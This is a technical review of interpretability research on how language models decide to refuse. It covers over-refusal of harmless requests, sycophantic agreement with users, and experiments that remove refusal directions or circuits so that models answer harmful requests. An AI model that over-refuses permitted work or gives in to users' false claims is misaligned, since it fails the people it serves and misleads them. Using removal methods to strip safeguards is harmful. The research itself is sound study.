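Joad and colleagues used SAE features to explain why different directions have such similar effects. For each set, they ranked features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. Many features ranked highly for every kind of refusal. Others appeared in only one or a few sets, such as features linked to legal disclaimers or to replies like "I don't understand". Each refusal direction would then be a different mixture of the shared features and its own specialised ones. Steering along any of these directions would activate the shared features and cause a refusal, while the specialised features would shape its wording.

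Steering experiments support this explanation. Steering Gemma along the average direction of just ten highly ranked features raised both refusal and over-refusal, while random features had much weaker effects.

The size of the core is uncertain. Joad and colleagues took the top 1,000 features for each set and report that 878 to 893 of them appeared in all eleven lists, depending on the layer. But some pairs of lists shared only 731 features, and within a layer, all eleven lists can't share more features than any two of them do. An SAE also activates few features at once, so many of the 1,000 may barely distinguish refused requests from answered ones. The overlap among the ten features used for steering would be more informative.

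The core may also have less to do with over-refusal than the steering results suggest. Joad and colleagues compared harmless requests that the model refused with harmless requests that it answered. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the usual one, which comes from comparing refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones. Over-refusal might therefore involve a different mechanism. But the usual direction could also reflect harmfulness more than refusal, in which case the two groups of harmless requests would hardly differ along it.

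### Refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety

Joad and colleagues' sets differ in topic and wording as well as in the reason for refusing. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by using 213 groups of four closely matched requests. For example, all four requests in a group might be about finding a phone number. In one the person is fictional, so the model can't know the answer, and in another the number is private, so the model shouldn't help. The other two are versions of these requests, changed slightly so that the model can answer them.

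They compared each refused request with its answerable version in six models, three of which they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. The direction for ignorance and the direction for safety had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. Son and colleagues also split each direction into a part that both share and a perpendicular remainder, with lengths of 0.92 to 0.95 and 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths add no new evidence, because they follow from the cosine $c$:

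$$\text{shared part} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}, \qquad \text{remainder} = \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

Even perpendicular directions would have a "shared part" of 0.71. The cosine itself is still high for two kinds of refusal with such different causes.

A probe trained on safety refusals recognised refusals from ignorance with 81% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on refusals from ignorance recognised safety refusals with 58% to 63% accuracy, not far above guessing. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more heavily on the part that the two kinds of refusal share. A simpler explanation is that the ignorance probe learned to recognise invented names, which wouldn't help it with safety refusals.

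They call the process "commit-then-specify": the model first commits to refusing, then adds the reason in its last layers. At the final layer, the shared direction promotes words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two directions separates words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Steering along the remainders changed the reason a model gave, which is consistent with Joad and colleagues' finding that the kind of direction mainly affects the wording.

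A model presumably has to register some reason to refuse before it commits to refusing. Lindsey and colleagues found early features for particular dangers and for known names in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the earlier layers probably represent the reason in another form, which the last layers turn into words. Son and colleagues' plot may also exaggerate how late the difference appears, because activations tend to grow from layer to layer and the plot doesn't correct for this growth. Nguyen and colleagues divide by the typical size of the activations at each layer when they compare refusal directions.

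Son and colleagues also kept only the groups where all six models refused the two requests they were meant to refuse and answered the other two. The shared direction therefore comes from clear cases. Whether a model refuses a borderline request, like the one about the wasp nest, may depend more on the particular reason for refusing.

### Circuits that depend on training

If models had one natural way to refuse, different training methods should produce similar circuits. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training each of three base models in three ways: on example replies, on replies with written reasoning about safety, and on pairs of better and worse replies. In all three models, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those produced by the other methods. The directions from example replies and from pairs were more similar to each other than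 to the direction from replies with reasoning.

The most important components also varied with the training method. In Llama-3.1-8B, one late attention head worked against refusal after every method, but its patching effect was −0.33 after training on example replies and only −0.15 after training on pairs. After training with reasoning, an MLP near the end of the model had the largest effect, at 0.90. In Qwen3-8B, MLPs were the most important components after every method, so the circuit also depends on the base model.

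Gemma-2-9B showed a different pattern after training on example replies or pairs. Every component the researchers tested had an effect between 0.24 and 0.47, which they describe as redundant encoding. But their patching tests whether refusal needs each component, so if the components backed one another up, each should have a small effect. The moderate effects suggest instead that the components' contributions add up or that the components feed into one another.

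In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for refusal circuits in models that had received no safety training. These models already refused between 16% (Mistral-7B) and 48% (Llama-3-8B) of the harmful requests in one test set. The researchers trained an on-off switch for every MLP neuron so that the model would refuse when only the selected MLP neurons were on, and comply when only those neurons were off.

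Running only the resulting circuits, which contained less than 1% of the neurons, produced refusals to every harmful request in a new test set, while running only the remaining neurons produced none. On another test, removing the circuits raised the rate of harmful answers from 33–48% to about 90%. Removing the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

However, the search included no harmless requests, so a circuit that refused everything would have met its criteria. The circuits may contain what a model needs to write a refusal rather than what it needs to recognise harm. This would fit Reblitz-Richardson's finding that chat training built the refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B largely from scratch. The base model could already be able to write refusals, and later training could link that ability to harmful requests.

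Yu and colleagues then followed the circuit through the early safety training of Llama-3-8B. The overlap between circuits from consecutive checkpoints fell from 98% to 78%, which they interpret as gradual change in the model. But they started each search from the previous circuit, and the search itself may drift. Restarting it several times from the same circuit at the same checkpoint would show how much of the circuit's change comes from the search.

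### Spare circuits and real backups

When Yu and colleagues ran independent searches at a single checkpoint, they found different circuits that could each produce refusals. On average, two circuits shared 26% of the neurons found in either one. If the circuits were equally large, about 41% of the neurons in each were also in the other. Random sets of this size would overlap by less than 1%, so the circuits differ considerably but share far more neurons than expected by chance.

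Yu and colleagues conclude that models implement refusal redundantly, with several circuits that can each produce it. But removing just one circuit from a base model almost eliminated refusal, which should not happen if the others were working backups. The circuits may all depend on neurons they share. Or, because the search required the model to comply once the circuit was removed, it may have selected neurons whose loss disables the other circuits too.

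A real backup mechanism takes over when another mechanism fails. Frank's results suggest that such backups exist, since Phi-4-mini still refused most requests after he intervened on many attention heads. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) found more direct evidence in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They searched for small sets of SAE features whose removal made the models answer harmful requests. In these sets, 1,656 of 2,538 features in Gemma and 77 of 110 in Llama were inactive on the requests where they seemed to matter.

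When Prakash and colleagues removed only the active features, rather than both active and inactive ones, the number of harmful requests that Llama answered fell from about 600 to 372 out of 861, and in Gemma it fell from about 280 to 103. The inactive features made a difference because some of them switched on once the active ones were gone. The researchers call these "hydra" features, after the monster that grows new heads. Removing equally many random active features produced no harmful answers in Llama and five in Gemma.

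In Llama, though, 97% of the features that switched on did so at the token that marks the start of every text. The model processes text from left to right, so its activations at that token can't depend on the request. The features there must have been responding to the intervention, not to harmful content in the prompt. They could still influence refusal, because later tokens can attend to the first one, but they don't look like a second system for detecting harm.

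The evidence from Gemma is more convincing. Its features activated on a wider range of tokens, and the opening marker accounted for only 16% of the activity. When the researchers turned these features up, Gemma described meditation as harmful, and with more steering it refused to discuss the subject. Even so, we can't infer the number of mechanisms from the number of features. Prakash and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features.

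### One decision or several

Most of this evidence is compatible with a one-dimensional account. Many reasons could contribute to one quantity, the model's overall tendency to refuse, and that quantity would still determine whether it refuses. The similar effects of Joad and colleagues' eleven directions fit this account, as does the high cosine similarity between refusals from ignorance and refusals for safety. The view that refusal has many mechanisms would then be right about the reasons and wording but wrong about how the model decides. Steering alone can't settle the question, because strong steering may activate the shared core even if ordinary requests lead to refusal through other mechanisms.

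Requests that give a model two weak reasons to refuse would be a better test. The table below uses invented numbers to compare two models. One adds up the strengths of its reasons and refuses when the total exceeds 5. The other has a separate mechanism for each reason and refuses only when the strength of at least one reason exceeds 5.

| Danger | Need for a professional | One pooled decision | Separate decisions |
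|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | answers | answers |
| 0 | 3 | answers | answers |
| 3 | 3 | refuses | answers |
| 6 | 0 | refuses | refuses |

The wasp nest request could belong in the third row, since it is somewhat dangerous and is a job many people would leave to a professional. Researchers could write versions that raise only one of these concerns and versions that raise both. If the model answers when a request raises either concern alone but refuses when it raises both, it must combine them somewhere.

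In a second test, researchers could look for that place inside the model. They could find a direction that predicts refusal for several kinds of request, then clamp the activations along it to the same intermediate value for every request. If the decision depends only on this value, the model should refuse every kind of request at the same rate. If it still refused dangerous requests more often than requests for professional advice, it would have another mechanism for refusal.

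The user's need for the front door would also affect refusal differently under the two possibilities. If the model makes one pooled decision and weighs that need at all, the need should reduce refusal by the same amount whatever the reason for refusing. If the model makes separate decisions, the need might lead it to give advice it would otherwise leave to a professional, without changing a refusal based on the danger of the ladder.

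## What the refusal decision responds to on borderline requests

A model's response to the wasp nest request doesn't show whether it registered the danger. It may refuse because of something else, such as the wording, or it may register the danger and give the steps anyway. Accounts of refusal disagree about which of these happens. If helpfulness and harmlessness compete, a model that gives a harmful answer has still registered the harm, whereas a faulty detector would explain both harmful answers and over-refusals as misjudgments of the request.

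*Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, names the four possible outcomes of a harmful request. One judge model assesses whether the reply shows awareness of the hazard, and another assesses whether it withholds the requested help.

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the harm | genuine refusal | informed compliance |
| Misses the harm | blind refusal | deflection |

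A judge that reads only the reply will miss any harm that the model's activations represent but the reply doesn't mention, so the activations are a better guide to which row a request belongs in.

Deflection suggests that the model's harm detector is faulty. Informed compliance rules that out, but it doesn't prove that anything outweighed the harm. A stage after detection may have failed instead, as seems to happen in Sarvam-30B. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports the same kind of failure in languages with little training data, based on separate measurements of whether activations distinguish harmful from harmless prompts and whether the model refuses.

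When a model refuses a harmless request, the explanation depends on the strength of its harm signal. A strong signal means the harm detector raised a false alarm. A strict gate that responds only to harm could not produce a refusal when the signal is weak. The contest model from the earlier toy example could, because it refuses at help 1 and harm 2, where the harm is slight but the reason to help is even weaker. A mechanism that responds to something other than harm could also produce such a refusal.

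### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used activations to sort requests into these cases. Chat templates add a few marker tokens after the user's request to show that the user's turn is over. When the researchers left these tokens out, models refused far fewer harmful requests. A model has read the whole request before it reaches the markers, so something that matters for refusal must happen on them. The researchers therefore compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

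They first averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. These two averages can't separate harmfulness from refusal, because they differ in both. The model's mistakes can. For each mistaken refusal or answer, the researchers measured which average its activation $h$ was closer to, for example with

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

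where each $\mu$ is an average. A positive score means that the request looks more like a refused harmful one.

| Request | Closer at the end of the instruction to | Closer at the end of the prompt to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | refused harmful requests | answered harmless requests |
| Harmless, but the model refused | answered harmless requests | refused harmful requests |

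Zhao and colleagues found that activations in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 clustered by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by the model's behaviour (refusing or complying) at the end of the prompt. They also checked the neighbouring tokens, and only the last token of the instruction showed the harmfulness pattern in all three models.

Both kinds of mistake are evidence against the idea that the models simply misjudge which requests are harmful. The models had generally registered the harm in the harmful requests they answered, and their activations on the harmless requests they refused had looked harmless up to the user's last word. These are tendencies across groups of requests, however, and a borderline request like the one about the wasp nest may fall between the harmful and harmless averages at both positions.

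*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises an objection to its own result. The activations at the end of the prompt might still cluster by the model's judgment of harmfulness, and that judgment might be wrong. The clusters alone can't rule out that the model judges a request correctly at first and then misjudges it a few tokens later.

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. The harmfulness directions varied between categories of risk, while the refusal directions were more consistent, as we would expect if several detectors fed one decision. Training a model to accept harmful requests left the harmfulness signal mostly intact, so the researchers proposed using it as a safety detector, called Latent Guard.

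The low cosine is weak evidence by itself, because the directions come from different tokens. Reblitz-Richardson found that in GPT-OSS-20B, the harm direction had a cosine of 0.16 with a refusal direction from further downstream, but 0.977 with one taken at the same token from overlapping sets of prompts.

Differences between layers give some independent evidence that recognizing harmfulness is separate from refusing. In Sarvam-30B, the harmfulness direction is almost perpendicular to the change that accompanies refusal. Kompella and Mahajan found that harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart at layer 9 of this model, while the change that accompanies refusal kept growing, from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) found a similar separation over the course of training. A probe could detect harmfulness even in models without chat training,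 while in chat models the MLPs' contribution to refusal was stronger and more specific to harmful prompts.

### Asking the model about harm

Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering can't show that the directions represent different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a task they called reply inversion, in which detecting harm and refusing lead to different words. They follow the user's request with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and instruct the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

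| The user wants to make | No steering | Steering along the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction makes the model refuse in an ordinary conversation, but in this test it makes the model say "Certainly", a word that usually opens a helpful reply. The direction must therefore do more than promote apologies.

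The result for the refusal direction is less clear. Zhao and colleagues say that adding it leaves the model's judgment unchanged, because the model still answers "No" about the cake. But a direction that promotes negative words would also keep that answer at "No". The bomb example is more informative. Adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". If that answer expressed a judgment, the model would now consider a bomb harmless. More plausibly, the direction promotes "No" whatever the question.

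A reader of the researchers' online summary asked whether the "refusal rate" in this test was the share of "No" answers. If so, the reader argued, the refusal direction had failed to produce a refusal, because a model that says "No" has answered the question instead of declining to answer it. One of the researchers confirmed that the rate counted "No" answers. The researcher said that the direction is named for its usual effect, and that it may work at a shallow level by producing words that mean refusal in the context. The researcher also said that if the prompt didn't request "No" or "Certainly", the steered model would sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes say something like "No".

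The exchange affects how we should interpret other steering experiments. When Arditi and colleagues added a refusal direction to Gemma 7B, it warned that yoga "can be dangerous". The model may have generated this warning because the refusal it had already begun needed a reason, even if it did not represent yoga as dangerous.

Reblitz-Richardson repeated the harmfulness half of the test on newer models. Adding the harm direction reversed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B and, in an initial test, 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. A stricter test on Llama compared the harm direction with random directions of the same strength. There, the harm direction reversed no answers and shifted the model towards answering "safe". The causal evidence that the harm direction changes judgments is therefore stronger for Qwen than for Llama.

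### Harm or wrongness in general

Even if a harm signal can cause refusal, the model might normally refuse for broader reasons. For example, a glowing review of a café the user has never visited would be dishonest but not dangerous. The dishonesty should count towards refusing if refusal draws on the model's general sense of right and wrong, but should make little difference if refusal draws only on harm.

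Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3-7B by patching activations between matched requests. In an illustrative pair, one user wants help embezzling from an employer and the other wants help handling the employer's money honestly. At the token just before the reply, the study measured two quantities: how far the activations lay along the refusal direction, and how far they lay along a direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgments. Copying the activations for one request into the run on its partner changes both readings. The study then copied only the part of the activations that lies along $k$ directions for moral content, which came from stories, fables and everyday moral choices. The result is a fraction:

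$$R(k) = \frac{\text{change in the reading after patching } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{change in the reading after the full patch}}$$

A value of 1 would mean that those directions carry everything in the patch that affects the reading.

| Moral directions patched | Moral judgment | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

The model's judgment kept drawing on more moral content as the study added directions, but the refusal reading stopped rising after the third. A single harm direction moved that reading by 0.33 on the same scale, at least as much as all sixteen moral directions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3 refuses because of harm in particular. If so, the model could recognise that the café review is dishonest without becoming much more likely to refuse the request.

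If the harm direction accounts for a third of the change in the refusal reading, two thirds must come from elsewhere. About three quarters of the change came from outside the sixteen moral directions. Sources other than harm could include the topic, the wording or even the value of helping, which the study did not try to measure. The result therefore shows that refusal in OLMo-3 depends little on general moral content, but not that it depends only on harm.

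The sample was also small, with 42 pairs in two batches of 23 and 19. Refusal levelled off in both batches, but the study gives no interval for the gap between judgment and refusal at each step. A related measure of the difference was 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39. This includes zero, so chance could explain the difference. In a separate test, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most seriously harmful requests, so the study had to rely on movement along the refusal direction instead of actual refusals.

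In other models, refusal seems to depend on more factors. The table gives the fraction of each reading's response that the moral directions account for, and the fraction of the refusal response that the harm direction accounts for by itself.

| Model | Judgment | Refusal | Refusal, harm direction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.59 |

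Llama-3.1-8B is the clear exception, as its refusals drew on moral content about as much as its judgments did. Unlike in OLMo-3, removing the refusal direction also lowered accuracy on moral judgments, from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left it almost unchanged. Qwen2.5-7B falls somewhere between, but 19 pairs were too few to tell whether its refusals draw on less moral content than its judgments do. The evidence for a fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, is only correlational. While the model was reasoning, its refusal direction had a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the moral content unrelated to harm.

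Reblitz-Richardson treats only the OLMo-3 experiment as a full causal test, and the comparison with Llama depends partly on which layer is used. The Llama figures come from layer 12. By layer 16, patching in harmful content still raised Llama's refusal reading, but patching it out had no clear effect, perhaps because the refusal was already determined by then. Still, many studies of refusal use Llama-3.1-8B, and their findings may not apply to models like OLMo-3.

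None of this shows that the model weighs the user's interests against the harm. Broad moral content could include the good an answer would do, but the moral directions came from examples of right and wrong conduct, not from requests that differ in how much the user needs help. In the wasp nest example, a model that draws on broad moral content might respond to the risk to a neighbour's child as well as the risk to the user, but not to the blocked front door.

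### How harmless wording comes to trigger refusal

Over-refusal usually affects requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). The wording could make the model register harm that isn't there, or it could trigger refusal without any harm signal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) varied alarming wording and actual harm separately in prompts to Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model refused 59% of alarming but harmless prompts and 8% of plain harmless ones. It refused every harmful prompt, with or without alarming words. These results led Kwon to withdraw an earlier claim that refusal responds to a feature separate from harm.

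Harmless wording can also trigger refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety training links refusal to everything in a harmful example, including its innocent parts. In one training example, a user asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents. A model that learns to refuse this request may also learn to refuse others that mention filing cabinets, office documents or "the steps to" do something.

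To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from training requests. They call what remains a refusal trigger. The filing cabinet request, for example, became a question about how to retrieve documents "legally and securely". GPT-4o then rewrote each trigger in three stages, moving further from the original each time. The final version of the filing cabinet trigger was "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment."

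They gave these requests to a version of Llama 3 with its safety training undone, before and after they trained it to refuse. The new training minimized

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{\text{harmful}} \ell(\text{refusal}) + (1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{harmless}} \ell(\text{answer})$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for failing to produce the reply in brackets, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between learning to refuse and learning to answer. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the model refused as follows.

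| Harmless request | Refused before training | Refused after training |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Close paraphrase | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| Some details removed | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| Only the general aim kept | 2.0% | 45.4% |

The model refused less often as the wording moved away from the training example, but it still refused nearly half the requests when only the general aim was left. With $\alpha = 1$, which leaves out the harmless examples, it refused 96% to 100% of requests at every stage. The triggers therefore explain part of the over-refusal, and the rest looks like a general tendency to refuse.

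When the researchers replaced about 22,000 general harmless examples with 248 built from the triggers, refusals of ordinary user requests fell from 57% to 21%, and refusals of school mathematics problems fell from 96% to 1%. Attack success on one set of harmful requests rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. The drop in refusals supports the idea that the model had learned the wrong cue, since it could learn a better one from a few well-chosen contrasts. But school mathematics problems have little in common with burglary, so the new examples must also have weakened the model's general tendency to refuse.

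The refusal decision also depends on how the refusals in the training data are written. *Refuse without Refusal* split the replies used in safety training into a stock apology and an explanation of why the request is harmful. The stock apology caused false refusals, and training on the explanations alone reduced them while keeping a similar level of safety. One possible reason is that the apology is the same for every request, so it doesn't help the model learn which part of the request was the problem.

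### False alarm or refusal without harm

These training experiments show where over-refusal comes from, but not whether the trained model represents the prompts it over-refuses as harmful. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded that it does. They trained probes to separate 100 malicious prompts from 100 ordinary harmless ones in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, then tested them on 100 harmless prompts of a kind that models tend to refuse. The probes classified these much like the malicious prompts. When the researchers converted Llama's activations into words layer by layer, the over-refused prompts gave a mixture of "sure" and "unfortunately", while the ordinary harmless prompts gave words such as "sure" and "glad".

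This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found that over-refused requests cluster with harmless ones. The results probably differ because Zhang and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the input, where Zhao and colleagues found that requests cluster by whether the model refuses them. Zhang and colleagues also removed harmless prompts that might cause over-refusal from the training set, so a probe that detected a coming refusal would have separated harmful prompts from harmless ones just as well as a probe that detected harm. Applying the same probes at the last token of the user's instruction would help to show which of the two they detect.

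The mixture of "sure" and "unfortunately" is weak evidence of a contest between helpfulness and harmlessness. A contest might produce both words on the same prompt, but so could uncertainty about whether the request is harmful. Converting activations into words shows which words the activations correspond to most closely, not what caused the activations.

Over-refusal seems to differ from ordinary refusal in more than strength. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B harmless tasks with sensitive content, such as translating an alarming sentence into French. They took the model's average activations on refused harmful requests and on refused harmless tasks, then subtracted its average on answered harmless tasks from each. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.41 at layer 17.

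A simple model shows how that figure could arise. Suppose that the usual refusal direction has a harm part of length $a$ and a perpendicular refusal part of length $b$, and that over-refused tasks have only the refusal part. The cosine between the two directions is then

$$\frac{b}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

which equals 0.41 when the harm part is about 2.2 times as long as the refusal part. The cosine of about 0.1 that Joad and colleagues found for over-refusal would need a harm part ten times as long. If over-refused tasks registered as fully harmful, and nothing else differed, the cosine would be 1. A low cosine therefore fits refusal without a harm signal, but differences in subject matter and noise from small samples would lower it too.

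Maskey and colleagues also found that the activations for over-refused tasks stayed close to those for answered tasks of the same type. A refused translation task, for example, resembled other translation tasks, not harmful requests. The researchers infer that over-refusal depends on the task. Some similarity between translation tasks is expected, because they all open with much the same words and those words shape the activations. In the five original task types, all 48 over-refusals came from translation and sentiment analysis, so the main comparison between tasks covers only those two.

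Their interventions suggest that over-refusal and correct refusal share part of a mechanism. Removing the usual refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20% and over-refusals from 55% to 25%. Steering fitted to each task eliminated over-refusals but also cut correct refusals to 30%. No single attention head had much influence. When the researchers copied one head's output at a time from a prompt the model answered into one it refused, the strongest heads changed only 3 of 49 over-refusals.

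Chatbots can also refuse people who say they are thinking about suicide, even when they ask for nothing harmful. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond to posts from people with suicidal thoughts. They computed a refusal direction from general harmful and harmless instructions, leaving out any about suicide or self-harm. They then tested Phi-4-mini on three sets of posts, chosen to include many that the model refuses. It explicitly refused 20% to 31% of the posts, depending on the set. Removing the refusal direction lowered this to under 1% in every set, while removing a random direction left it at 17% to 29%. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar.

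So the models refused these posts through the same direction they use for harmful requests. As Goel and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that the models interpreted the posts as harmful requests. If the direction mainly promotes the words of a refusal, as the reply inversion test suggests, any cause of refusal could act through it.

When the researchers added labels for the suicidal themes in each post, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on one set of posts fell from 12.9% to 1.2%. If the model had been refusing simply because it detected a dangerous subject, naming that subject should have made it refuse more. The labels may have corrected a misreading by making it clear that the user was in distress, not asking for instructions. But neutral instructions can also make models refuse less, so the labels may have reduced refusals without changing how the model interpreted the posts.

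## Whether the pull to please the user is a single mechanism

If helpfulness and harmlessness compete inside a chat model, something must push it towards helping. One candidate is the helpfulness neurons in reward models, but those models only score replies. Another is the pull behind sycophancy. A model that accepts a user's false claim or flatters a poor plan seems to put pleasing the user ahead of accuracy. The same pull might make it answer a dangerous request, such as giving the ladder instructions for the wasp nest because the user wants to hear them.

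If a single mechanism produces the pull to please the user, different ways of pleasing the user should share an internal signal, and weakening that signal should make the model refuse harmful requests more often. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly in separate studies.

### How a stated opinion changes the answer

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small models multiple-choice exam questions and added a sentence in which the user said they believed one of the wrong answers. The models picked the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%).

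Users' claimed expertise made almost no difference to agreement, which varied by at most 4.4% in any model between self-described beginners, intermediates and experts. A model that treated the user's opinion as evidence should have agreed more with experts than with beginners, whereas a model with a pull to please would agree with either. Models also agreed 13.6% more on average with opinions in the first person ("I believe") than with opinions attributed to someone else ("They believe"), which fits a pull to please the person in the conversation.

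Part of the effect can't depend on pleasing anyone, though. One of the seven models, Pythia 6.9B, is a text predictor with no chat training, yet it too must have picked the user's answer at least 46.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A tendency to repeat an answer that has just appeared in the text would be enough to explain that.

To see when the opinion takes effect, Wang and colleagues converted the residual stream into logits after each layer and rescaled the logit $l_x$ of each option:

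$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min}}$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's answer pulled ahead between layers 16 and 19, and the correct answer never gained the strong preference it had when the user gave no opinion. The researchers conclude that the opinion stops a preference for the correct answer from forming. If so, the two answers don't compete, unlike in GPT-2, where the logits for the true word and the copied word rose together. But the rescaled score can't show this, because the correct answer's logit could rise without changing its score. For example, the correct answer scores 0.5 whether the logits for the user's answer, the correct answer and the lowest answer are 3, 2 and 1 or 15, 10 and 5.

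Their patching experiment is also less informative than it looks. Copying activations from the run without an opinion reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and copying in the other direction raised it to 47%. But they patched layer 32, the model's last. The answer has already been computed by then, so copying the activations necessarily copies the answer too.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the opinion's influence earlier in the model. They compared three versions of each question: a plain one, one with a false opinion from the user, and one with no opinion in which the correct answer and a wrong answer had swapped letters. The second and third versions both change the letter that the model gives, but only the second does so because of the user's opinion. They then copied activations at the last token from the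 plain run into each of the other two.

In Llama-3.1-8B, this began to restore the original letter at layer 17 in the swapped version, but at about layer 12 in the version with an opinion. So the opinion reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer. A small set of early attention heads carries it there. The user's answer could be decoded from these heads with probes, but the correct answer could not. When Chen and colleagues ablated a few of the heads, most of the sycophantic agreement disappeared, while accuracy on plain questions hardly changed. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the effect was spread across more heads.

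These heads do more than copy words. Eight of the ten most influential ones were the same when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for example by writing "the lightest element" instead of "hydrogen". The overlap was just as large when the questions were open-ended and when the user gave an opinion only after the model had answered.

The later heads that normally retrieve the correct answer then retrieve the user's answer instead. This looks more like a faulty retrieval than a decision to please the user after retrieving the correct answer. Similarly, in the wasp nest example, if the user adds that knocking the nest down with a long pole is perfectly safe, the remark might lower the model's estimate of the danger, leaving less harm to weigh against helping.

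The opinion heads may not be specific to users either. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that factual sycophancy is probably a failure of the more general process by which models take in information from the context, and that they give the user's position too much weight. Chen and colleagues tested their ablation on prompts with a false opinion or no opinion, but not a correct one, so it might also stop a model from learning from a user who is right. Attributing the same false answer to a reference book would help to show whether the heads are specific to users. If the same heads lead the model to adopt the answer in both cases, they are part of a general process and not a pull to please.

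### Giving in to doubt

Users can also pressure a model without proposing an answer, for example by asking "Are you sure?" Chen and colleagues found that four of the ten most influential early heads for this kind of pushback were also among the top ten for stated opinions. That is far more overlap than expected by chance, since Llama-3.1-8B has over 500 heads in those layers and two random sets of ten would rarely share even one. Several of the heads specific to this pushback encoded the model's original correct answer, and the researchers infer that these heads suppress it. The two ways of giving in to the user seem to rely on mostly different components, with some in common.

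Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues studied the same kind of reversal in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B (*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, 2026). They trained probes to separate conversations in which the model dropped a correct answer from those in which it kept one, then steered the models along the probes' directions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that the models abandoned for wrong ones.

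| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Probe directions in attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Random directions in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering a few middle-layer attention heads worked best. In Llama, steering those heads in random directions produced about a third of the improvement, so some of the effect probably came from disturbing the model. Steering the residual stream did little, even though a probe on it had classified Gemma's conversations with 99.6% accuracy.

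Genadi and colleagues also compared their directions with truthfulness directions found by other researchers. The average cosine similarity between the two sets was −0.22. Steering towards truthfulness made both the first and second answers more accurate but did not make the model give in less often, so holding firm seems to need more than a general tendency to tell the truth.

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B on trivia questions with four kinds of pushback. They computed the difference in mean activations between cases where the model gave in and cases where it held firm. In a 52-case pilot, the resulting direction seemed to work, with an AUROC of 0.81. But Qwen's activations have 1,536 dimensions, and with so many more dimensions than cases, a difference in means can separate almost any two groups,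 even ones chosen at random. On questions left out of the calculation, the AUROC was 0.53, about the same as guessing.

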